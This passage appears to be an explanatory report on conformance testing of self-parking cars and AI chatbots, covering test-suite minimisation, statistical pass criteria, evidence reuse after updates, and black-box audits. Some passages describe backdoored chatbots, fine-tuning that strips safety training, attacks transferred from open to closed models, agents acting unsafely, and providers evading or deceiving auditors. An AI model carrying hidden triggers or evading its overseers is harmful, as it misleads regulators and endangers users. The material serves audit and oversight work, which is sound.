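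All of these experiments used code coverage to decide which tests to keep. *Requirements Coverage-Guided Minimization for Natural Language Test Cases* (Pan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied a case much closer to regulation. An automotive company supplied 736 tests, written as steps in ordinary language, for 54 requirements. Each test covered one requirement, and together the tests had detected 220 different faults.

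Covering all 54 requirements takes 54 tests, or 7% of the full suite, but those tests found only about 26% of the faults. To find more faults, Pan and colleagues fixed the number of tests in advance, included at least one per requirement, and chose the rest to make the set as varied as possible. They measured how similar tests were by comparing the words in their descriptions, and searched for the most varied set with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidate sets. The table compares this method with random selection that also covers every requirement.

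| Share of tests kept | Faults found, varied tests | Faults found, random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| 40% | 78.7% | 65.5% |
| 90% | 98.6% | 96.4% |

When only 7% of the tests are kept, choosing varied tests makes almost no difference, because one test per requirement already fills the suite. Variety helps most when a moderate share of the tests is kept. With half the tests, the method found 86% of the faults, but this was the best of many settings that Pan and colleagues tried on the same data, so another company should expect somewhat less. The original suite was also very repetitive, detecting each fault nearly twelve times on average, and a less repetitive suite would miss more faults after the same cut.

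### Why one test rarely settles a requirement

The hitting-set definition assumes that any one test in Ti is enough to check ri. Yoo and Harman warn that this may be false for functional requirements, which concern what a system does rather than which lines of its code run. In the parking suite, for example, r1 applies on every level of the car park, but the minimal suite {t2, t3, t4} covers it only through t2, at the brightly lit drop-off point. A car that cannot detect a pedestrian in the dark would pass all three tests.

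Small changes in circumstances can also affect how language models behave. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agent safety, notes that an ambiguous tool setting or two conflicting instructions can lead an agent to carry out an unsafe action instead of asking for confirmation. An agent that handles one payment request safely may send money to the wrong person when two contacts share a name.

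One remedy is to cover each requirement with more than one test. In *Test Suite Minimization of Evolving Software Systems*, Goyal, Shyamasundar and colleagues (2019) tried versions of the greedy methods with "k-coverage", where k is the number of tests that must cover each requirement. With k set to 2, the condition for r1 in the integer programme becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 2. The parking suite then has no solution, because r4 and r6 have only one test each. Requiring only one test for those two gives a solution, but it keeps all five tests.

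However, requiring more tests doesn't ensure that they differ. Two stops at the same drop-off point would satisfy k = 2 for r1 without showing how the car behaves in the dark. It is usually better to split r1 again, into stopping in good light (covered by t2) and stopping in the dark (covered by t1). The smallest suites then have four tests, and one of them is {t1, t2, t3, t4}, which greedy selection had chosen by mistake. Repeating the same test many times serves a different purpose, measuring how reliably the car passes in one situation.

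### What to cover when code coverage fails

Dividing requirements by condition means choosing which conditions to use. In conventional software, code coverage can partly guide this choice. Testers keep a test if it runs code that no other test runs. This works badly for learned systems, because a neural network carries out much the same calculations for every camera image, whether it shows a child or an empty aisle. One drive through an empty car park could run nearly all the network's code. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, which code coverage doesn't measure.

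A regulator with black-box access could not measure code coverage. Cruciani, Miranda and colleagues write in *Scalable Approaches for Test Suite Reduction* that testers of ordinary software also often lack the coverage data or formal models that most methods for reducing a test suite need. Regulators can instead measure coverage of the situations in which they test a system and of the behaviour they observe.

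**Scenario parameters.** A tester can describe each test by the features that vary between situations, such as light, slope, the size of an object and the car's speed. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) investigated which features predict failure. It sampled 6,122 of more than 32,000 simulated tests of a lane-keeping system, and the car had left its lane in half of the sample. Some features described the road, such as the sharpness of its bends, and others described the car's motion, such as its speed and steering angle. Programs trained to predict the outcome did best when they used both kinds of feature.

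For a parking test, this suggests recording the car's speed when it met the dummy as well as the dummy's position. But testers learn how the car moves only by running the test, so they can use these features to choose tests only if they have an earlier run of the same or a similar car. The simulated roads also had no junctions or roundabouts, which limits how far the results apply to car parks.

The parking scenario described earlier has eight positions, three levels of light, two floor conditions and four dummy sizes, which makes 192 tests. Combinatorial coverage reduces this number by requiring only that every *pair* of values occurs together in some test. A small dummy, for example, must be tested at every position, in every level of light and on every floor condition, but not in every combination of the three. Eight positions and four sizes make 32 pairs, so at least 32 tests are necessary,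 and a careful arrangement covers all the other pairs within the same 32. At ten runs per test, the scenario then takes 320 drives instead of 1,920.

Position, size and light together have 96 combinations, and 32 tests can include at most a third of them. If the car fails only when a small dummy stands behind a curve in dim light, pairwise testing may well miss it. The regulator can require every three-way combination of the features it considers most dangerous and only pairs for the rest.

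Yoo and Harman describe another method for reducing the number of tests, in which Schroeder and Korel vary only the inputs that can affect the output under test. A wet floor should not affect the hand-over procedure, so tests of r4 could leave it out. This argument is weaker for a learned component, since reflections on a wet floor might affect a camera in ways no engineer intended.

**Diversity of behaviour.** Tests that look different may make the system do the same thing. Harder and colleagues used software to find regularities in a program's observed behaviour, and dropped a test only if the regularities stayed the same without it. Their suites were larger than those reduced by code coverage but detected more faults. A test body could apply this idea by recording each car's braking, stopping distances and waiting times, and keeping the tests that produce new behaviour.

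Chen and colleagues measure how much unsafe behaviour an existing set of tests for AI agents misses. A language model turns each test case into a safety rule that would prevent the failure. A greedy set cover algorithm then picks a compact set of these rules, which the agent receives as instructions. Another model writes several hundred new scenarios, and those in which the agent still acts unsafely count as uncovered. Across three published benchmarks, more than 20% of the new scenarios were uncovered.

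That figure may overstate the gap. An agent can fail a new scenario because no rule covers it or because the agent ignores a rule that does, and the figure includes both kinds of failure. The main experiments used three small models from 2024, which probably follow long lists of rules less well than current models do. Another language model judged which actions were unsafe. The method is still useful for ranking suites, since a suite whose rules prevent more of the new failures has presumably covered more kinds of failure.

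### Shrinking the active suite, keeping the pool

Harrold and her colleagues intended the reduced suite to replace the original, but Yoo and Harman point out that the same methods can select a temporary subset while the full collection is kept. A temporary subset is much safer for a regulator. If it leaves out a test that turns out to be important, or that is needed again when the rules change, the regulator still has that test, along with its pass criterion and past results.

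The active suite should start from full coverage of the current requirements, because no authority can defend leaving a legal duty untested. The regulator can then add tests for the conditions that matter most. Jeffrey and Gupta, also in the survey, kept a test that was redundant on one list of things to cover if it added something on a second list. In the parking suite, the second list might contain "object in the dark" and "blocked camera", which would bring back t1 and t5, the two tests that minimisation removed. That restores all five tests, but in a pool of hundreds, many tests would add nothing on either list and could be left out.

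Past failures can also guide the selection. Shi and colleagues calculated that, with perfect foresight, a suite about a fifth of the original size would have missed none of the later failures. But the best predictor they tested, a reduced suite's record on earlier failed builds, was not reliable. So the regulator should still run the whole pool from time to time, perhaps for each new type and once a year for products that change often. If a stored test catches a failure that the active suite missed, the regulator should move it into the active suite.

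There is little experience of how well such arrangements work outside research. *State of Practical Applicability of Regression Testing Research* (Greca, Miranda and Bertolino, 2023) reviewed 79 studies that claimed industrial relevance and found that few of the methods had been evaluated on industrial or large open-source systems, and that fewer still were in use. A traceability table and a standard solver are a sensible place to start, since staff can check the results by hand. The pool also needs upkeep, because dummies wear out, software interfaces change, and a test that nobody has run for three years may no longer work when the regulator wants it back.

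## How many runs a pass needs

A parking car that hits the dummy in one out of ten runs on average has a 35% chance of completing ten runs without hitting it. After choosing the active suite, a test body therefore has to decide how many times to run each test and how many failures to allow.

### Clean runs and failure rates

Suppose an authority will tolerate a failure rate below 1% in some situation. Let p be the probability that the car fails a run. If the runs are independent of each other, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The authority wants any car with a failure rate of 1% or more to have at most a 5% chance of passing. Worse cars pass less often, so it only needs to check the borderline case:

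0.99^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the car needs 299 clean runs. For a rate below 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995 runs.

As a shortcut, n clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 divided by n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Three hundred clean runs give a limit of about 1%. The shortcut slightly overstates the limit for short tests. For ten clean runs it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

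The 5% tolerated chance of a wrong pass (α) is a choice. ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise when a vehicle's sensing or software falls short although nothing has broken, uses the same reasoning for test drives. The required distance is −ln(α) divided by the accepted rate of hazardous events. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard works with 67% confidence, or an α of 33%. That α would require 111 clean parking runs instead of 299, while an α of 1% would require 459.

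The 5% is the chance that a bad car passes. The share of passing cars that are bad can be much higher. If every car submitted had a failure rate of exactly 1%, about one in twenty would pass, and all of those passes would be wrong.

### Forgiving some failures

A rule of no failures is hard on good cars. A car with a failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. The authority can forgive one failure if it asks for more runs. The chance of at most one failure must then stay within 5% for the borderline car:

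0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 473. The table continues the calculation. In every row, a car with a failure rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of failing a car whose true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 913 | 0.25% |

The test body has to choose its row before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and then decides to continue to 473. The borderline car now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending road tests this way, which is very tempting because each failed campaign is so expensive.

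### Twenty requirements at once

A car usually has to meet many requirements. If there are twenty, with independent tests that each have a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good car, the car has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of wrongly failing at least one. If each test instead takes 299 runs and allows no failures, even a car that fails 0.1% of runs on each requirement has a 99.7% chance of failing at least one test.

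The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated error by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance of a wrong fail at 5%, each of the twenty tests may wrongly fail a good car only 0.25% of the time. The test plan in the last row of the table meets this limit but needs three times as many runs. Relaxing the 1% limit would also reduce wrong fails, but it would let worse cars through.

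The chance of a wrong pass does not add up across tests in the same way. A car that breaks one requirement still has to pass the test for that requirement, and its chance of doing so is at most 5% however many other tests there are.

By contrast, an authority that tests cars already on sale has to prove a violation. For each requirement, it calculates a p-value, the chance of results at least this bad from a car that complies. Suppose the three lowest of twenty p-values are 0.001, 0.0026 and 0.03. All three are below 0.05, so without a correction the authority would report three violations. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, leaves one. Holm's method compares the lowest value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on until a value is above its threshold. Here it finds two violations, because 0.0026 is just under 0.05/19. Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni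 and never finds fewer violations, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except its simplicity.

### Stopping when the result is clear

Running all 913 tests on a car that has already hit the dummy six times wastes time. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets testers check the results after every run without raising the chance of a wrong verdict. They choose a bad failure rate and a good one, here 1% and 0.1%, and divide the probability of the results so far at the good rate by their probability at the bad rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by 10. If each kind of wrong verdict may occur at most 5% of the time, the car passes when the ratio reaches 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05) and fails when it drops to 1/19.

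A car passes after 326 runs if it has no failures. One failure adds about 255 runs. A car with two failures in the first 185 runs fails the test immediately, so a car that hits the dummy in one run out of ten usually fails the test after about 20 runs.

A flawless car needs slightly more runs here than under the fixed rule. The savings come from weak cars and from being allowed to continue after a failure, which Betschinske and colleagues also consider the method's main benefit. They criticise an earlier proposal for driver assistance systems for setting one of the two reference rates worse than the acceptable limit, which shortened the test but removed the cap on how often a substandard system passes. In the parking example, the bad rate equals the limit, so the cap holds. A car whose rate falls between the two reference rates can take a long time to test, so the authority should also set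 a maximum number of runs and treat an undecided test as a fail.

### Runs that represent real use

All these numbers depend on each run being an independent, random draw from the conditions in which people will use the car. Test programmes rarely choose runs this way.

If each of the parking test's 32 pairwise arrangements is driven ten times and none of the 320 drives fails, the failure rate seems to be below 1%. But a car tends to do the same thing in the same arrangement. If the ten repeats always agreed, the evidence would amount to only 32 independent runs, which support only the claim that the rate is below 9%. Successive decisions on the road are also linked, and Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call independence an approximation at best.

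Language-model testing has the same problem when testers ask a model the same question many times. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors (the typical distance between a measured average and the true one) that treat answers to related questions as a cluster. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library based on this work, the corrected errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A published margin of 2 percentage points should then be between 3.3 and 5.

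The same review cites Feng and colleagues on another source of error, the AI model that often judges the answers. If the judge notices only 80% of failures, a 1% failure rate appears to be 0.8%, and a pass needs 373 clean runs instead of 299. Feng and colleagues show how to calibrate such a judge before certifying a failure rate.

Hazard scenarios are chosen deliberately, which breaks the assumption of random draws. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that testing by scenario has no sound rule for when to stop and doesn't estimate the remaining risk. They propose measuring the probability that a system fails in a scenario drawn at random from real use. This equals the failure rate for each type of scenario multiplied by how often that type occurs, summed over all types.

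Suppose the path is clear on 95% of real parking trips, a well-lit pedestrian is in the way on 4%, and a dimly lit one on 1%. The car fails 0%, 1% and 10% of the time in these situations, so its failure rate in use is 0.14%. Testers who divide their runs equally between the three situations will measure a failure rate of about 3.7%. If they leave out the dimly lit pedestrian and weight the other two correctly, they will measure about 0.04%.

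Some methods test scenarios even further from normal use. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) uses each simulation's result to choose the next scenario, with the aim of finding failures. This search found dangerous situations with a tenth to a hundredth of the simulations that a full grid needed. It is a good way to find faults, but the share of failures it produces can't be used to estimate the failure rate on the road.

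A regulator can still draw conclusions from hazard tests. The most modest claim covers only the scenario tested. For example, 299 clean runs with a pedestrian behind a curve, at randomly varied speeds and light levels, support a claim that the failure rate in that situation is below 1%. This may be all the authority needs if the legal duty names that situation. To make a claim about overall use, the authority must weight the results by how often each situation occurs in real use. Somebody has to measure those frequencies, and they change with new roads and roadworks.

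Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, describe a third possibility. If the tests contain a higher proportion of difficult situations than real use, and the failure rate within each situation is the same in both, the overall failure rate in the tests cannot be lower than the rate in use. An upper limit on the failure rate in the tests then also holds in use. The argument depends on knowing which situations are difficult, which is often unclear for a learned system.

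Simulation makes large numbers of runs practical, but adds uncertainty about how well the results match the real world. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. Thousands of runs in a single simulator would give a precise failure rate for that simulator, but that rate could still be wrong for a real road.

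### When failures are too rare to count

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether test driving could show that self-driving cars are safe. Their benchmark was the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they meet it, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade report, quotes this figure from their study. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

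The programmer Derek Jones calls Kalra and Paddock's figure of 400 years "just silly", since 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replies in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a manufacturer can prove before mass use begins. Putting 100,000 unproven cars on the road assumes they are already safe enough, which is what the manufacturer has to prove.

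Strigini has a different criticism, that no assessor starts from complete ignorance. Suppose that, before any parking tests, an assessor has good reason to be 90% confident that the car's failure rate is 0.01% or lower. A pessimistic assessor would put the other 10% of belief just above the 1% limit, where a bad car is hardest to detect. The odds are then 9 to 1 in the car's favour, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each clean run multiplies the odds by about 1.01, so the car needs 76 clean runs instead of 299. If the assessor starts at 50% confidence, the car needs 296.

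This is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate before testing, which nobody can really justify. The conservative version needs only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend, and gives the lowest confidence consistent with them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses this method to reduce the 275 million miles to 69 million. The reduction comes entirely from the prior belief, so an authority should examine the reasons for the 90% at least as closely as the runs.

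### The old and new versions on the same tests

After an update, a test body often wants to know whether the new version is worse. Comparing the two pass rates wastes information if both versions took the same tests. Here is an invented result for 500 tests:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 470 | 15 |
| **Old version fails** | 5 | 10 |

The pass rate fell from 97% to 95%. If the two sets of results were separate samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. But both versions took the same tests, and 480 of those gave the same result for both. Of the other 20, 15 went from pass to fail and 5 from fail to pass. If the update had made no difference overall, each of these 20 would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur 4.1% of the time. The paired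 comparison therefore provides fairly good evidence of a decline, stronger than the pass rates alone provide.

Some of the 20 changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Running the old version twice shows how many results change without an update, and *A Calibrated Instrument* includes such a check. It also sets in advance how large a difference counts as harmless, because failing to find a decline is weak evidence that there was none, especially in a short test.

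Reusing the same tests also gives a biased estimate of the new version's reliability. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* points out that this happens because developers change software in response to earlier test results. (Frequent reuse of hidden tests causes a related problem.) The paper recommends testing both versions on new inputs drawn at random from real use. Testers rely on what they know about the old version where the two behave alike, and check by hand only the cases where they differ.

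### Restarting the count

Suppose a car has completed its 299 clean runs on each of twenty requirements, and its maker then updates the software. If the count restarts, the car needs another 5,980 runs. Monthly updates would bring the total to about 72,000 runs a year.

Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, writes that every software update may invalidate earlier experience. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests of the same software version. It adds that using data from earlier versions of machine-learning components is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain what has changed inside them. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions.

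Salako and colleagues find that standard too strict. They argue that small changes can ruin reliability but rarely do, so the old record should still count, but for less. Deciding how much less is difficult. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates this for a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The claim being assessed is that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in the claim is 84.4% with no winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The 1,000 winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 additional summer ones.

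Applying this to software changes gave a strange result at first. Salako and colleagues calculated that clean runs of the old version raise confidence in the new one up to a point, after which further clean runs lower it. This happens because the belief that the new version is "probably no worse" is vague. It allows for the new version being worse precisely when the old one is excellent, and a long clean record makes it more likely that the old one is excellent.

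*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes the paradox by requiring a stronger belief, that the new version is no worse than the old with some fixed probability, whatever the old version's true failure rate. Evidence from the old version then always helps, but before any new runs, even an unlimited clean record cannot guarantee more confidence in the new version than the assessor has that the update did no harm. With the parking figures, an assessor who is 80% sure the update did no harm still needs 157 new runs to reach 95% confidence. An assessor who is 90% sure needs 76, and one who is 95% sure needs none.

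So the dispute is mostly about how sure anyone can be that an update did no harm. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and her co-authors would estimate this from how often similar changes have turned out badly. They mean changes that engineers can analyse, such as adding an independent safety monitor that can stop the car. But retraining a network can break things that used to work, as happened in the language-model updates that Sheng and Lu studied. Until an authority has a better record of past updates to the kind of system it is testing, it should restart the count after retraining and give partial credit for earlier runs only when engineers can isolate a change's effects.

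Being certain that the new version is better does not justify reusing the old estimate. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using the old system's reliability distribution as the starting belief for the new one gives optimistic results. For example, an improvement might turn a fault that testers would find within a few runs into a rare one that goes undetected for hundreds.

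A maker can release some cars before the new count is complete. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, in which use expands in stages and safe operation in each stage supports a cautious prediction for the next. The first stage still exposes some people to a system with a short safety record, so the authority has to decide how many cars that stage may include.

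## Testing a system without seeing inside it

A regulator can buy a self-parking car and drive it on its own test track. A chatbot usually runs on its provider's computers, so the regulator has to send it questions over the internet and study the replies. What the regulator can conclude from those replies depends on how much else the provider lets it see and on whether it is testing the same system that everybody else uses.

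### Five levels of access

Suppose the chatbot answers questions about medicines, and the law sets rules for its advice, records and training data. The table shows what a regulator could check with each kind of access.

| Access | What the regulator can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, as customers use it | Whether the chatbot states the right maximum dose; whether it gives men and women the same advice | Rare failures, if the provider limits the number of questions; which version answered |
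| Dedicated test interface | The same, over thousands of runs with fixed settings | Whether customers get the same system |
| Probabilities and logs | How close the chatbot came to a wrong answer; what it told real users | Why it answered as it did; anything the provider did not log |
| On-site inspection | Training data, record-keeping, the developer's own test results | Anything that inspectors do not know to ask for |
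| Code and weights | Behaviour that ordinary questions do not bring out; the exact version | Where the training data came from; that no failure exists |

Seeing a language model's probabilities can greatly reduce the number of test runs a regulator needs. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the first word of a dangerous answer has a 2% probability, a regulator that sees the probabilities learns this from one run, while one that sees only the replies needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that word at least once.

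A regulator can run several kinds of test using only the public interface. *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models* (Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) describes an IBM tool that compares some answers with known correct ones. It also runs tests that don't require knowing the right answer, in which it changes a detail that should not matter, such as a person's gender or the spelling of a word, and checks that the answer stays the same. The tool needed only black-box access to the model, but its users had to upload the training data so that it could generate realistic inputs. A regulator without that data has to find realistic questions elsewhere, perhaps from pharmacists.

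*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) separates "white-box" access to a model's weights and inner calculations from "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and internal test results, because one kind of access does not replace the other. For example, a regulator that has the weights but no documents still can't tell whether the developer trained the chatbot on patient records without permission.

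### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues point out that testers can try only a tiny share of a system's possible inputs. Testers choose the ones that seem relevant, so they miss failures caused by inputs they wouldn't think to try. An extreme case is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A medicines chatbot with a backdoor could answer 10,000 ordinary questions correctly and still recommend a lethal dose whenever a question contains a certain phrase.

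Black-box access also prevents testers from examining the parts of a system separately. If the chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. If the regulator cannot tell which, it will not know whether the chatbot will still refuse such requests after the provider changes the filter.

White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. Testers can calculate how each small change to an input would push the output towards a failure, and use this to guide the search. They can also find out what the model can do without its safeguards by training it further on a few harmful examples. In several studies, this almost entirely undid the safety training.

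Testers who can see inside a model can sometimes look for evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Testers with black-box access can only look for examples of this. If nothing in the model's internal state distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike.

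Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. A regulator that can only query a model through an interface can do the same. Methods for reading a model's internal state are also imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, and an authority would probably not want to base a verdict on them alone.

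*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works for any kind of AI system, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and produces evidence of how the system behaves. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more than this.

Whether a conformance test needs access to a system's internals depends largely on the requirement. If the law requires a chatbot to state the correct maximum dose of paracetamol, a few hundred questions drawn at random from real use can show whether it does, to a stated level of confidence, and access to the weights would add little. But if the chatbot must never help someone poison a relative, no number of replies can show that it complies, because people who want that help will word their requests in ways the testers did not think of. White-box methods would at least make the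 search for failures more thorough.

### Secrecy and supervised access

Developers worry that auditors will leak their weights or trade secrets, and people could also misuse a leaked model. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they take the risk of leaks seriously and describe several ways to reduce it.

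A developer can run the regulator's analysis programs on its own servers and return only the results. The regulator can then use white-box methods without getting a copy of the weights, and can develop its programs beforehand on a mock version of the model. Deciding which results are safe to return is difficult. For example, the product of the weights and the signals passing through them may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Developers would need a way to object to particular requests, and somebody would have to rule on the objections.

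Inspectors can also work in a secure room at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, and AI auditors could do the same. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors might then be less of a risk than the developer's own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

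Even with these arrangements, a developer still has another reason to refuse access, because inspectors may find something that harms its reputation or exposes it to lawsuits. As of early 2024, every publicly known external audit of a leading model had been black-box. Developers seem unlikely to offer much more access unless the law requires it.

### Is the tested system the one in use?

Inspectors can take a car from the production line and compare it with the approved type, but they cannot do this with a chatbot on a provider's servers. They can use a software identification number to see which version a company has declared, but not to check whether that version is running.

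Hosted models often change because providers update them, switch to a cheaper model, or send requests elsewhere when their servers are busy. Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that worsened Claude's responses in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model.

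The obvious checks work badly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several of them on compressed models, which store each weight less precisely and so cost less to run:

- Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style could not tell the compressed copies from the originals. They were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.
- Asking a model what it is revealed at most its family and developer. A hidden instruction to claim another identity usually defeated even that.
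- Benchmark scores barely differed. One large model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%.
- A statistical comparison of two batches of replies had some success when the compressed copy answered every request. When it answered only 20% of them, the test raised the alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider.

Comparing the probabilities a model uses to generate its replies was the most sensitive software check, but many providers do not publish them. Even identical copies of a model give slightly different probabilities on different hardware.

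Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to detect changes to a model from its replies alone. They set the randomness to zero, so that the model should always choose the most probable next word, and searched for prompts where two words are almost exactly tied. Tiny variations in the computation then determine which of the two the model gives, so its reply varies when the prompt is repeated. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time.

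A regulator could collect 50 replies to each of five such prompts at the time of approval. Each later check takes three replies per prompt, or 15 requests. In trials on nine small open models with deliberate changes, the method scored 0.9, meaning it would rate a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one nine times out of ten. The best earlier black-box method scored 0.61 at the same cost. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched the provider's public notice that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

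The method needs no access to the weights, but it found suitable prompts on only 78% of the 131 services searched. It also failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester cannot see the first words the model produces. An alarm does not show whether a change affects safety or compliance, so it makes sense to rerun the active suite after one. Each check takes 15 requests, so a regulator could run one every day and run the full suite only when something has changed.

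A provider might also send only some requests to another model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by measuring how unlikely the approved model would be to write each reply. Honest providers use different settings, which make all the replies somewhat more or less likely, so the method first adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch. It then counts the replies that still look very unlikely and raises an alarm if there are too many. To do this, the regulator needs a copy of the approved weights, which a provider could deposit at a secure facility.

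An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 US cents in fees. The table shows how often simulated audits detected substitutes for one model, Qwen3.8-27B, under ordinary user settings. The simulated audits were built partly from real replies.

| Substitute | Answers 5% of requests | Answers 10% | Answers 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
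| Previous release, run by an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, run by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Doubling the number of requests did not help with the last case. This is a serious gap for a regulator, because a provider that updates its model without approval will be running a model closely related to the approved one.

Across 26 honest services, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%, and most rates were far below 1%. At the highest rate, a service audited monthly would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so a regulator should test again before imposing any penalty. Another service, which discloses that it adds hidden instructions to every request, set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. A regulator might welcome that alarm, since hidden instructions can change a chatbot's behaviour as much as a new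 model can.

### When a provider recognises the regulator

These checks all work only if the provider treats the regulator like any other customer. A provider that recognises test questions could answer them with the approved model and use another for everyone else, as some diesel cars cut their emissions only during official tests.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public advertising library for fraudulent advertisements. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up, which made the library look cleaner to the regulators.

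A provider can also replace its model after the test. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a provider that may do this as long as the new model gives the same answers to the questions already asked. Suppose a regulator checks a bank's decisions on 1,000 out of 100,000 possible loan applications. If the bank's model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions, the bank can change any of the other 99,000 decisions while keeping those 1,000 the same. The paper proves that in that case, no strategy for choosing the questions protects better than choosing them at random. Repeating the same test later would not reveal the switch, which is one reason to keep some hidden tests in reserve.

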